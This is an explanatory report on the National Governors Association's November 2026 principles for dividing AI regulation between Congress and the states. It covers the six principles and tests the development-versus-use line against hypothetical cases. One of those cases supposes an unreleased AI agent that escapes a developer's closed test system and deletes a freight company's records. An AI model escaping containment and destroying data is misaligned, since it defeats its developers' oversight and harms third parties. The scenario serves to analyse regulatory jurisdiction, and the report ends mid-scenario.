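# The National Governors Association's November 2026 principles on federal and state authority over AI

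## Background: the governors, Congress and the dispute over who regulates AI

On 22 November 2026 the National Governors Association, which brings together the governors of the American states and territories, published a set of principles for governing artificial intelligence. A bipartisan group of its members, the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance (the Council), wrote them. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) says the principles are meant to help states build a shared approach, make state rules more consistent with one another, and inform the new Congress as it works on a federal framework. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute at the time, and states had been writing their own rules. The governors were entering a dispute over how much of that state law should survive once Congress acts.

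### The association and how it takes a position

A governor is the elected head of a state's executive branch. Governors run the state's agencies, sign or veto bills passed by the legislature, and can issue executive orders, which are instructions to those agencies. The National Governors Association, which dates from 1908, is made up of the governors of the 50 states and of five territories and commonwealths, including Puerto Rico and Guam. It presents itself as the voice of those 55 leaders in *Governor Office Engagement*, a description of its services. Part of its work is practical help, such as sharing one state's lessons with the others or preparing newly elected governors for office. The rest of its work is lobbying. According to the association's *State/Federal Relations*, its staff keep in regular contact with congressional leaders and senior administration officials and coordinate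 task forces of governors on particular subjects.

An executive committee of nine governors supervises all this on behalf of the rest. The association's members elect a chair, a vice chair and seven others to the committee each July. It has general authority over policy and primary responsibility for questions about the division of power between Washington and the states (Peck, 2026, *NGA Announces New Executive Committee, Commemorates the Power of Service*). The current committee, for 2026–27, has five Republicans and four Democrats.

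*Governors Adopt Policy Positions During NGA Winter Meeting* illustrates an older procedure, in which committees on subjects such as commerce or health recommended a text and the governors adopted it at one of their meetings. The National Governors Association's executive committee can now adopt at least some texts alone. The association's September 2026 revision of its Principles of Federalism provides that the principles become permanent policy once the committee adopts them and stay in force until the committee votes to amend or revoke them.

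An informal rule of consensus matters more than either procedure. Eric Wohlschlegel, the association's communications director, said in the Washington Examiner's *Democratic governors' unity fractured over how to approach Trump administration* that the association issues public statements only when governors of both parties agree, though he acknowledged that one statement that year had gone out without such agreement. CT Mirror reported that in 2025 Kevin Stitt, the Republican governor of Oklahoma who chaired the association before Moore, also wanted it to avoid subjects without consensus and leave them to the Democratic and Republican governors' own organisations.

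The rule faced a hard test that autumn, after Texas sent Illinois National Guard troops, the part-time military forces that governors ordinarily command. Two Democratic governors, Gavin Newsom of California and JB Pritzker of Illinois, threatened to leave the association unless it took a stand. Stitt criticised the deployment personally, but the association did not. Newsom then kept California in the association but stopped paying its dues, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom to stay in National Governors Association after threats to leave*.

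The same division of labour had already appeared in AI policy. In 2025, when Congress considered a moratorium (a temporary ban on making or enforcing state AI laws), a group of Republican governors wrote to its leaders asking them to drop the idea, and the Republican Governors Association published the letter. When President Donald Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws that December, five organisations of state and local officials responded in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*. The governors' association was not one of them. A joint text on AI from governors of both parties was therefore something of a departure.

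Such a text is not legally binding. The association has no power to make law, and its positions serve mainly to guide its lobbying of Congress. Congress can ignore them, as can member governors who dislike them and the state legislatures, which pass the state laws in question and do not belong to the association. A position can still carry political weight, most of which comes from having signatures from both parties. Ed Rendell, a Democrat and former governor of Pennsylvania, recalled in Governing, a magazine on state and local government, that a letter "had a lot more impact" when Mitch Daniels, the Republican governor of Indiana, signed it too. Governors who must all accept a sentence will tend to settle on a general one, so readers should expect some general wording in the November principles.

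### Federalism and the terms of the dispute

Federalism is the division of governing power between the national government and the states. The US Constitution lists the national government's powers and reserves the others to the states, so most of the law Americans encounter in daily life is state law, including family law, contract law, most criminal law, and the rules for schools and many kinds of business. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law.

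Governors have limited means of resisting a federal statute once Congress has passed it. The National Governors Association tells its members that states cannot nullify federal laws and that governors should avoid suggesting they can. It says governors can still criticize a law publicly, sue, or refuse to spend state resources on enforcing federal policy. A governor who wants to keep a state AI law therefore does better to influence the federal statute while Congress is still drafting it, which largely explains why the Council addressed its principles to a Congress that had not yet met.

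AI fits awkwardly into the old division because the same product can be a national and a local matter at once. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that builds a model is its developer, and the person or organisation that puts it to use is a deployer. Suppose a company in California trains a model and a hospital in Ohio uses it to answer patients' questions. The company is the developer and the hospital the deployer, and if the answers harm a patient, the fault may lie in the model, in the way the hospital set it up, or in both. Ohio has regulated hospitals for a long time. It has much less hold over how a company two thousand miles away trains a model that people in every other state also use. (Some companies are developer and deployer together, as when the maker of a model also runs a chatbot for the public.)

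### How the Council came about

The association had worked on AI for some time before it had a Council, focusing mostly on jobs. Its working group on AI and the future of work was to deliver a guide for governors in November 2026, according to the association's *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work*. At a panel that summer in Oklahoma City with Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, and Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, the association announced a $1 million partnership with RAISE US to support state AI policymaking. RAISE US is a nonpartisan group that helps workers adapt to AI.

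At the same summer meeting, governors were revising the association's federalism policy, last changed in 2015, to cover AI regulation. Two governors led the revision, the Democrat Josh Stein of North Carolina and the Republican Phil Scott of Vermont. John Dinan, a political scientist at Wake Forest University who advised the association on the revision, said both parties have used federalism opportunistically, depending on which held power in Washington. Cox similarly said of Republicans that defending state authority is easy when the other party runs the federal government, and that the truer test is whether state leaders still defend it when their own party does. Both remarks appear in News From The States' *Governors and lawmakers say they're getting serious about states' rights* (2026). The association adopted the revised policy in September, and it lists artificial intelligence among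 the areas where conflict with Washington may arise.

Moore, who had become chair at the end of the summer meeting, announced a governors' group on AI on 1 October 2026, in an Associated Press interview after a speech at an innovation conference in Baltimore. ABC News carried the interview under the title *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026). Moore criticized Congress for leaving Washington until after the November elections without passing anything on AI. He also criticized Trump's meeting with AI executives at the White House that week, calling it a "billionaire boys club" and asking who in the room had argued for more transparency or firmer rules. He said that the White House and Congress have a leadership role that belongs to them alone, but that governors could not stand by while it went unfilled.

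Moore was to draw up a framework with Mike Braun, the Republican governor of Indiana and the association's vice chair, and said that other governors from both parties planned to join.

ABC News noted that in the month before the announcement, the governors of Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia had issued executive orders or taken other steps to set standards for AI. All five are Democrats. The Republican examples in the same account, Cox in Utah and Greg Abbott in Texas, concern restrictions on the data centres that run AI models. Governors of both parties were therefore acting on AI that autumn, but not all on the same issues. Their agreement that something must be done was a weaker basis for a common text than agreement on specific measures would have been.

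Moore's project became the Council, led by four governors, two from each party. All four also sit on the association's nine-member executive committee, which decides its policy.

Moore had the most direct experience of how quickly rules on AI go out of date. He signed an executive order on AI in 2024, and by October 2026 he described parts of it as "antiquated now". In September he had signed another, on data centres, and he had asked Maryland's legislature to repeal a tax exemption that predated his term. Braun, the vice chair, is also the association's chair-elect, so the work could continue after Moore's year in charge. Stein had worked on the federalism revision.

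Cox's position best shows how a Republican could sign up without breaking with the president. Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026) reports that Cox, speaking in Washington in February 2026, supported the Trump administration's wish to unleash American AI but defended the right of states to pass safety laws, above all to protect minors. The Council's name is compatible with both parts of that view. "Dominance" is the administration's term for competition with other countries, and a governor can want American companies to lead the world in AI while also wanting a state law on how chatbots may interact with children.

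### Washington in November 2026

Moore's charge of inaction fairly described Congress. In late September, as the Senate entered its last week before the elections, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a weak one on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). Individual members had done more. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, held a briefing for lawmakers with outside experts, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Neither effort had produced much agreement on a law.

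The White House did not want the kind of AI regulation Moore had in mind. Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", stressed competition with China, and preferred voluntary commitments from companies, such as the accord he and technology executives signed at the end of September.

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so they will lead the writing of any federal AI law from January 2027, when their majorities begin. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reported on 4 November that they had taken seven Senate seats from the Republicans to reach at least 54 of 100, and that the Associated Press estimated they would finish with about 255 of the 435 House seats. Within days, Democratic lawmakers and their aides were describing plans for a large number of bills on AI systems and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats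 planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The article said this would be a sharp change from the outgoing Republican Congress, which had mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it.

Democrats can pass bills more easily in the House than in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to prolong debate and so block a vote. The 54 Democratic senators would need six Republicans to join them. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that Trump also keeps his veto. Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of each chamber. On the early counts, and with every member voting, the Democrats would be 13 votes short in the Senate and about 35 short in the House. A federal AI statute before 2029 therefore needs either Trump's consent or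 enough Republican votes to override him, and in most cases it needs some Republican senators even to reach his desk. This makes a text with Republican governors' names on it more useful than it would be if one party could legislate alone. But Republicans in Congress may not follow Republican governors, because they do not share the governors' interest in keeping state power.

The association's membership was also changing. In the week before the principles appeared, 14 governors and 19 governors-elect attended its forum for new governors in Park City, Utah, according to the National Governors Association's *ICYMI* (2026). Moore and Braun closed the forum. The governors-elect, more than a third of the membership, would take office only after the Council had finished its text. They would then do much of the work of pressing it on the new Congress, or quietly let it drop.

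## What the governors' document says

The document that the new governors inherit has six principles. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, paraphrases all of them. *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Charles, 2026), a critical article on the conservative site Townhall, quotes some of the wording. Most of the principles apply to both the federal government and the states. Only the principle on the division of roles gives the two levels of government different jobs, and it matters most in the argument with Congress.

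### Divided federal and state roles

According to Stanciuc, the federal government would deal with the national and cross-border dangers of building AI. States would remain free to protect their residents and to govern how people and organisations use AI in areas of state responsibility. Charles adds that the governors want federal leadership on national security, infrastructure and international cooperation.

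Congress would therefore have to legislate on the large risks that come with building AI, which it has not done, and leave room for state law on the uses of AI. The governors warn that they will judge any attempt at preemption by the association's Principles of Federalism. States would continue the protective work they already do and look to Washington on dangers that cross their borders. For example, a governor who fears that a new model could help someone build a weapon would turn first to the federal government. Looking to Washington is a concession from officials who spent the autumn complaining that it had done nothing.

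How much the governors concede depends on what they mean by federal leadership. States can follow the federal government's lead and still have their own laws, as they do on pollution and workplace safety. If the governors mean that only the federal government may act on AI development, they concede much more.

It is unclear what "infrastructure" means in Charles's list. Moore had signed an executive order on data centre development in September, and in October the Associated Press counted Cox among the governors cracking down on it. Letting Washington decide where data centres go would mean giving up a power these governors had just used. They may have meant something more clearly national, such as power lines between states.

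This principle comes closest of the six to a request that Congress could accept or refuse. It specifies which level of government should handle which kind of problem but does not define the exact boundary.

### Innovation together with public protection

The governors want policies that advance innovation and protect the public at the same time. Charles quotes the heading as "Advance innovation AND protect the public" and says that it applies to federal and state governments alike. Both articles quote Cox as saying, "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety."

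The governors also justify their position, arguing that the United States "will not win the AI technological race", in the words Charles quotes, unless the public believes the technology is safe and will benefit people. This argument suits its audience because the Trump administration talks about AI mainly as a contest with China. The governors accept the contest and present safety as a condition of winning it. A Republican governor can use this argument to defend a state safety law without disputing the president's goal.

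It is harder to say whether the reason is true. A company can train an excellent model in a country where most people distrust AI, because the public doesn't directly supply the chips, electricity and skilled staff that training requires. Distrust could still slow a country down if hospitals and schools decline to use AI products, or if residents fight the data centres that companies need. The governors' reason is more convincing if winning the race means using AI widely than if it means building the most capable model first.

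The principle gives legislators a general aim. The governors want both safety and innovation but do not rank them, and lawmakers most need guidance when a safety rule would slow innovation. Suppose a bill required companies to test new models for two months before release. The public would get some protection, but a company would lose two months to its competitors. A supporter and an opponent of that bill could each quote the principle in a committee hearing.

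### Help for workers facing disruption

The governors also call for help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Stanciuc's paraphrase does not specify what kind of help or how Congress and the states would divide the task.

States have more practical means here than over the training of models. They run unemployment insurance within federal rules, and they oversee community colleges and public job-training programmes. The association has also worked on this subject longer than on the rest of the list. In July, *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership to Promote States’ Efforts* (Peck, 2026) announced the agreement with RAISE US, whose $1 million is meant for developing state policy. That is about $18,000 for each of the association's 55 members, which might pay for some advice but would retrain very few people. Any large programme of help would need money from Congress or state budgets.

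Stanciuc's paraphrase of the principle mentions only help for workers facing disruption. Moore went further in the National Governors Association's press release when the principles came out, promising that governors would work on "making sure that workers have a voice in deployment of new technology". Help for workers usually arrives after an employer has brought in the new system, in the form of retraining or income support. A voice in deployment comes earlier, and might mean requiring employers to consult staff before software starts to schedule their shifts or score their performance. Many employers who would welcome public money for retraining would resist that requirement.

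### Safeguards matched to evidence

According to Stanciuc, safeguards should match credible, evidence-based risks, and governments should review them regularly as the technology changes. Both recommendations apply to Congress and the state legislatures.

The instruction about evidence is easiest to follow for harms that have already happened, such as those in complaints to a state attorney general about a chatbot's conversations with children. For rare and very large harms that have never occurred, legislators have to decide whether test results, near misses or expert judgement are enough. The Associated Press described increasingly dire warnings from technology executives that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Trump called such fears a hoax. Both sides could accept a sentence about credible, evidence-based risks, because they disagree about which risks are credible.

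The governors apparently do not think the same sentence rules out early regulation of frontier models, though a strict reader could use it to block almost any rule on them until something goes badly wrong. According to Stanciuc, who cites Bloomberg, their plan also calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models and would require developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. Both measures would produce evidence that could support later safeguards. They are also the most specific requests in the plan, and Stanciuc reports them separately from the six principles.

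The governors ask for regular reviews but don't say what form they should take. Parts of an order Moore signed in 2024 were out of date two years later, and the request reflects that experience. Legislators could give a law an expiry date, which would force them to vote on it again, or order an agency to report on it every few years, though they could ignore the report. They could also let the agency update the technical details itself, which is faster but gives power to unelected officials. Texas and a few other states hold regular legislative sessions only every second year, so a yearly review there would have to be a report or an agency update.

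### Rules that do not duplicate or conflict

The National Governors Association's principles say that federal and state rules should avoid duplication and conflict. Conflict is simpler to resolve, because federal law already prevails where a company cannot obey both. Duplication is more common. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious failures to a federal agency, and a state required the same report to a state office. A company could comply with both laws by filing twice, but it would object to the extra paperwork.

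Either the state or the federal government has to yield in such a case, but the principle does not specify which. The state could repeal its reporting duty or accept a copy of the federal report, or Congress could leave the matter to states that already have a working system. Each option removes the duplication but leaves the states with a different amount of power.

The principle is also hard to reconcile with the flexibility that the governors want for the states. One common design for a national law is a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. A state that exceeds the floor deliberately regulates the same conduct as the federal rule. Objecting to all overlap would mean objecting to floors, so the governors presumably object only to overlap that adds paperwork and no protection. That would be a sensible instruction to the people drafting a bill, but they would still have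 to decide, law by law, which overlap is useful.

Rules can also differ between states, and two states that both comply with federal law could still require different warnings on the same chatbot. The statement of purpose in the association's press release lists both consistency across state frameworks and a shared national approach as aims. By adopting the first aim, the governors accept part of critics' complaint that state AI laws are a patchwork. They want states to coordinate, whereas many of the critics want Congress to preempt state law.

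Coordination among states is slow because governors can propose and veto bills, but legislatures write the laws, and a shared approach would need most of them to pass something similar. States have done this in some fields by adopting a common model text, but Stanciuc's list of principles doesn't include one for AI. The association usually passes one state's experience on to the others, which may make state laws more alike over time but doesn't bind any state.

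### Large and small companies

The last principle in Stanciuc's list is that federal and state rules should not favour larger companies or keep smaller ones out of the market. It limits how Congress and the states carry out the other five principles.

The concern behind it is that complying with a rule often costs a small company as much as a large one. A $1 million safety audit, for example, would take 0.01% of annual revenue from a developer that brings in $10 billion a year. It would take 10% from a start-up that brings in $10 million, and the start-up might decide to build something else. A large company can even have reason to welcome a demanding rule if its competitors cannot afford to comply.

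Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small companies or by phasing in duties as a company grows. That works well enough where smaller companies pose smaller dangers. A small hospital supplier that uses a chatbot to answer questions about invoices needs little supervision. But a company with few staff could release a powerful model, and an exemption based on headcount or revenue would then excuse a developer that should undergo the independent reviews. Exempting models with limited abilities avoids this problem, though a government then has to measure those abilities. The principle identifies the result to avoid but does not specify how lawmakers should prevent it.

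### The statements in the press release

The association's press release describes the document as policy recommendations to ensure safety, promote innovation and clarify the roles of the states and the federal government.

Moore's broadest claim of agreement in it is one that hardly anyone in American politics would deny: "Governors from across the country agree that AI poses both opportunities and risks." Moore then said governors agree that humans must stay in control and that governors must protect their people, especially workers, consumers and children. Stanciuc's article took its headline from human control but does not list it among the six principles. Going by that list, human control is part of Moore's summary of what governors believe, with no rule for Congress or the states to adopt.

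Braun said states are moving quickly to make their workforces and their own governments "AI-ready". Moore spoke mostly of protecting people from the technology, and Braun of preparing them to use it. These positions are compatible and the document has room for both, but the difference in emphasis suggests where a more detailed text would have strained the partnership. A bill that paid for training and government software would suit Braun's statement, while Moore's would suit one that gave employees a say over their employer's software.

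### For whom the document speaks

According to the association's press release, the Council developed the principles and the association announced them. The release does not mention a vote by the 55 governors, so the principles may not be a position held by all of them, even though the association published them under its own name.

The National Governors Association has long produced texts in more than one way. *A Governors Guide to NGA* (2019) describes standing committees that develop policies, each with a council of governors' staff who draft the proposed positions. The chair may also name special task forces or lead governors to draw governors' attention to a federal issue. Moore's Council looks more like the second kind of group, since Moore, as chair, announced it and chose its subject.

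The executive committee could make the Council's recommendations the association's policy, but the Council's four leaders are one vote short of a majority on it. The governors promise to judge preemption by the Principles of Federalism, which are already the association's permanent policy and so have firmer standing than the new document.

The safest reading is that the document states the Council's position and that the association approved its publication. Because the association usually speaks only when governors of both parties agree, publication also suggests that no large group of members objected strongly. It does not show that any particular governor outside the Council supports all six principles.

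### What the principles leave out

The six principles, as Stanciuc reports them, are too general for officials to act on right away. They don't name a federal agency to handle the national risks. The choice of agency matters because one that exists to promote American industry would probably do the job differently from one that exists to prevent accidents.

The principles also set no threshold for which models count as advanced. A bill might base one on the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, or the model's results on tests of dangerous abilities. A low threshold would bring university laboratories and start-ups under the rules, while a high one may cover only a handful of companies and may miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

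The principles also include no penalties. A developer that expects embarrassment and lawsuits after reporting a serious security breach has a reason to stay silent, and without a penalty for silence, the duty to report depends on goodwill. The governors also don't put a figure on the help for workers or say who would pay the independent reviewers, who may be lenient with a developer that pays their fees.

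The governors offer Congress no bill text. This may be the largest gap, because the outcome of a dispute about federal and state power often depends on a few words. A statute that displaces state laws "relating to" AI models would reach much further than one that displaces only the state laws a company cannot obey while also obeying the federal rule.

There are good reasons to leave all this out. Four governors from two parties could agree on general aims within weeks of forming a group, but they would have needed much longer to agree on fines. A general text also stays relevant longer and leaves the governors free to bargain once Congress produces a draft. However, sponsors of quite different bills could claim the governors' support. One bill might give the federal government sole authority over the development of frontier models and let states regulate only their use. Another might set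 minimum federal requirements for developers and let any state add stricter ones. The sponsors of both could say that the federal government was addressing national risks and that states kept their flexibility to protect residents, but a state law on how companies train models would survive only under the second.

Some bills would conflict with the principles. A moratorium on all state AI laws, with no federal standard to replace them, would violate the division of roles in two ways, because the federal government would leave national risks unaddressed and states would lose the power to protect their residents. The principles also weigh against having each state police national security risks from frontier models on its own, which some of the more active states might have been tempted to try.

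## Developing AI versus using AI: the proposed line between federal and state duties

In Stanciuc's paraphrase, the governors want the federal government to handle the national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI, while states protect people and govern the use of AI within their own responsibilities. This wording divides problems both by stage (whether they arise while a company is building a model or while somebody is using it) and by reach (whether the harm stays within one state or spreads across the country and beyond).

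The tests give the same result for the examples politicians tend to choose, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or a landlord who screens tenants with unfair software. They give different results for the other two examples in this table.

| | Harm mostly within one state | Harm across states or countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Building** | A company trains a tutoring model for one state's schools, and it teaches pupils errors | A company trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon |
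| **Using** | A landlord screens tenants with unfair software | A criminal group uses a released model to attack power companies in ten states |

The principle clearly assigns the weapon case to the federal government and the landlord case to the states. On a strict reading, the federal duty covers only risks that are both national and arise in development, which would exclude the attack on the power companies, though no governor would want to handle that attack alone. A state could claim authority over the tutoring model under its power to protect people, since Stanciuc's paraphrase does not limit that power to the use of AI. The company could reply that training counts as development and is therefore a federal matter.

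An event in June 2026 shows the problem with dividing authority only by whether AI is being developed or used. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) recounts that the Trump administration, worried about what Anthropic's model Fable 5 could do in cyberattacks, used export controls to stop the company from giving foreign nationals access to it. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Anthropic had already built and released the model, so the immediate question was who could use it. Dividing authority only by stage would have left that question to the states, which nobody proposed.

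Drafts in Congress have drawn on both tests. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, would displace state laws on developing models for three years. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, according to the National Law Review, would displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which is closer to a reach test.

### What makes a risk national

A risk can be national because a single incident would affect several states, as when a cyberattack shuts down a shared power grid. It can also be national because the whole country has a stake in what happens at one place, such as a weapons laboratory. A looser definition would include any small harm that recurs in every state because the same product is sold everywhere.

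The governors probably don't intend the looser meaning. Companies sell most AI products nationwide, so it would give the federal government authority over nearly all of them, including the chatbots and hiring software that governors want to keep under state authority. States have long dealt with shoddy products and dishonest sellers without anyone treating each one as a national emergency. The narrower meanings also fit a recent request from states. In September 2026, 23 states asked Congress to regulate AI and warned of risks to national security and infrastructure, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

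A state's rule can affect people in other states even when the harm it addresses stays within the state. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe an economic theory that the most local government able to manage an issue should govern it, provided that government also bears the full effects of its policies. A California rule on training fails that condition if it raises prices or changes products for Texans, who had no vote on it. Fu and Phillips-Robins think a state's authority should shrink gradually as a market becomes more national, rather than end at a set point. On that view, any single line between federal and state duties is a simplification.

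### Where the line came from and who wants it

The United States has divided regulation of a technology between Washington and the states before. Electricity reached homes in the 1880s, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal regulator authority over wholesale sales between states while leaving sales to households with the states. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, uses this history to argue that nobody can settle such a division in advance. Congress had about fifty years of experience with electricity when it drew that line, while the governors proposed theirs four years after the release of ChatGPT.

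The distinction between developing and using AI has a history among investors. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (January 2025), Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued that governments should regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. He compared a model to a hammer, arguing that the law punishes people who use hammers to hurt others but has no special rules for making hammers. The law does have special rules for making medicines and cars, which weakens the comparison.

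Eight days later, the same distinction had become a way to divide duties between the federal government and the states. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) wanted Congress to take charge of laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of models while states enforced their existing laws in areas such as fraud and civil rights. Including "performance" extends the federal role well beyond development, since a model performs when people use it. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* kept the division and added that states may take the lead in fields such as insurance and education.

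The two versions differ in principle, since under one governments should leave development alone, while the other only determines which government may regulate it. They have the same effect if Congress takes sole charge of development and then passes nothing. The practical difference therefore depends on what the federal government would do with its authority. a16z's roadmap proposes federal testing for dangerous abilities and a short disclosure for each model, including who built it and which languages it supports. The governors want independent safety reviews and reports of serious incidents. They divide federal and state duties roughly as a16z does, but they expect much more of the federal government. They may have reached this division independently of investors, because it resembles the ordinary constitutional one.

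Investors hope that a single set of rules on development will spare start-ups the cost of following fifty different state ones. Perault points out that some start-ups have no full-time lawyer. Fu and Phillips-Robins expect large technology companies to keep seeking freedom from state regulation too. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome" national framework, a phrase that the National Governors Association's *In Summary* quotes from the president's December 2025 order. The division appeals to governors because they would keep authority over the subjects that residents complain to them about, while the federal government would pay for the specialists who test frontier models.

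State legislators have been less willing to give up authority over AI development. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that in June 2026 more than 200 of them, from 42 states and both parties, signed a letter opposing the Great American AI Act's preemption of state laws on model development. Cox, one of the Council's leaders, has also sought a larger state role than the stage test allows. In February, according to Nextgov, he supported a state role in regulating aspects of both development and deployment.

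### The argument for the line

A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop but little to supply to one more customer, so a company trains one model and sells it in every state. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development. a16z's *Who Regulates AI* warns that, without federal regulation, a state such as California or Florida could set the rules for the nation.

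This is a good reason for uniform rules, but it does not separate building from using, because companies also offer the same app in every state. Perault's own example, a messaging company that has to offer different versions in Florida and California, is about a product in use. Cost is a better argument for the line, because a company can cheaply show users in one state an extra warning, while training a separate model for that state would be prohibitively expensive. That argument applies to state rules that force a company to retrain, but not to everything a state might ask of a developer. Publishing a safety plan, for example, costs about the same whether one state requires it or three do. According to Bullock, the transparency provisions in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws are substantially identical.

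The next premise is that national security is a federal job. Bullock argues on practical grounds that the federal government has far more money and expertise for complex regulation than any state, and that an agency cannot build up that expertise within a few months of an emergency. Illinois, for example, requires audits of frontier developers but gives no agency explicit power to write the detailed rules for them. Bullock does not blame the law's drafters, because he thinks a state government lacks the means to run such a programme for companies based elsewhere.

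Federal capacity is of little use, however, if the federal government does not act. Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department would run much of the new regime under the House draft, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that a state may legislate during a deadlock in Washington partly to force Congress to act. Federal capacity supports a federal duty to deal with these risks, but it is a weaker reason to stop states from acting before Congress does.

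The last premise is that states traditionally handle local harms under their police power, the authority to protect residents' health, safety and welfare. Bullock treats this as a rule of thumb that works best for purely local problems, and many problems are only partly local. Airport noise, for example, bothers people who live near a runway but comes from aircraft that cross the country. Working out who should control it took court decisions, local and federal laws, and agency guidance.

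Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes a more damaging objection in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026). If only the developer can repair a faulty model, a state with no power over developers cannot protect its residents from that model. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay replying to Bullock, takes the opposite view. It points out that most companies that build AI products do not train their own models and can satisfy most state laws by changing the product around the model. Whether a state needs power over developers to protect its residents depends on the harm.

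### A companion chatbot that harms a child

A companion chatbot is a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. Suppose a company trains one to keep people talking as long as possible, and the chatbot encourages a lonely thirteen-year-old in Ohio to hurt herself.

Under the stage test, the federal government would be responsible for the chatbot's training, but offering it to a child counts as use, which would be Ohio's responsibility. Under the reach test, Ohio would act because the child and the injury are there. Congress would have a claim to act only if it counted the same danger in fifty states as one national danger.

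The dispute is over how much Ohio could achieve. *A Missing Word* lists several measures against chatbots that encourage self-harm, including filters on the chatbot's replies, parental controls and a procedure for passing users in crisis to help. Ohio could require all of them without mentioning training, so ARI goes too far when it argues that a company can obey a law against such chatbots only by training the model differently.

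These measures might still fail, because a filter has to recognise a harmful reply, and a long, affectionate conversation can do damage even if no single sentence looks dangerous. If Ohio prohibited the outcome, the company might have to retrain its model. *A Missing Word* reports that Bullock expects courts to treat a law as regulating development if companies can comply only by changing development, but it questions whether a court would go that far. A state's law would be more likely to survive if it regulated the service that children use.

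### Bias in a hiring tool

Suppose an employer in Indiana buys software that ranks job applicants, and the software penalizes women. Indiana could act against the employer under either test, because the employer is using AI and the harm is local. a16z agrees that civil rights law should apply to a company that deploys a discriminatory hiring tool.

Indiana may also want to act against the supplier of the ranking software, which may have built it on a model trained by another company. State laws often call such a supplier a developer. The Great American AI Act would treat the supplier's work as deployment if it had not trained or modified the model itself, because the draft's definition of development covers only models. The governors' phrase about companies developing AI could follow either usage. If the phrase is read broadly, the stage test would put most of the software industry outside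 state authority. The reach test still favours Indiana because the lost jobs are there, although a rule on the supplier could affect its customers elsewhere.

Proving unequal treatment by an algorithm is also difficult. ARI says the only evidence is in records that developers control, but an employer's own records can show how many men and women applied and how the software ranked them, which may be enough to establish a disparity. The developer's records are more useful for finding out why the disparity arose and how to fix it. Without them, Indiana could punish the employer or ban the tool, but it could not specify what changes would repair it.

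Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that discrimination law usually holds the employer responsible after discrimination has occurred, and that suing a software supplier is harder. Colorado's 2024 AI law instead put duties on developers before anyone used their systems. It became the favourite example of people who want Congress to preempt state law.

### A developer sued under state injury law

The parents of the child in Ohio might sue the chatbot's developer under tort law, the largely judge-made state law that lets injured people claim compensation, arguing that the company trained the model carelessly. The case would be a federal matter under the stage test, because the court would be judging development, but a state matter under the reach test, because the injury was to one child in Ohio.

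Many supporters of the split let state courts keep these cases. a16z's roadmap would have states continue to decide tort claims, and the Great American AI Act would leave in place remedies under common law, which judges build up through their decisions, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. This exception could let one state's court change how a company trains a model for the whole country, which the split is supposed to prevent a state legislature from doing. For example, if an Ohio jury decided that a training method was careless and awarded $50 million, the developer would probably change the method for everyone.

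The difference is defensible because a court acts after an injury and looks at the facts of one case, while a statute imposes duties on every developer in advance. But anyone who accepts these lawsuits also accepts that a state may sometimes influence development, so the remaining disagreement is about how it may do so. It is also unclear how much of liability law Congress would leave alone. In February 2025, Perault wanted Congress to take the lead on liability for content and intellectual property in AI products.

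### An agent that escapes from a test

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for example by running programs and sending messages. Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased agent inside a closed computer system. The agent finds a way out and deletes the records of a freight company in Indiana.

Both criteria favor federal authority. The Great American AI Act defines development to include evaluating a model before deployment, so the test counts as development. The harm also crossed a state line, and another escape might reach something more important than freight records. Indiana would have a smaller role. The freight company could sue for its losses, and state prosecutors could consider charges under ordinary computer-crime law, which was not written for AI.

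The point at which development ends remains disputed. A developer may use an unreleased model internally for months, perhaps to write software, before the public can use it. If the model escaped during that work, a lawyer could argue that the company was already using it rather than developing it. It would be odd for responsibility to pass from the federal government to a state because an engineer had given the model a real task instead of a test. The reach test avoids this problem because the damage in Indiana is the same in both cases.

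### A business that retrains an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so other people can download and alter them. Suppose a chain of dental clinics in North Carolina downloads such a model and trains it further on old messages from patients. The altered model then starts producing replies that advise patients to ignore symptoms that need urgent care.

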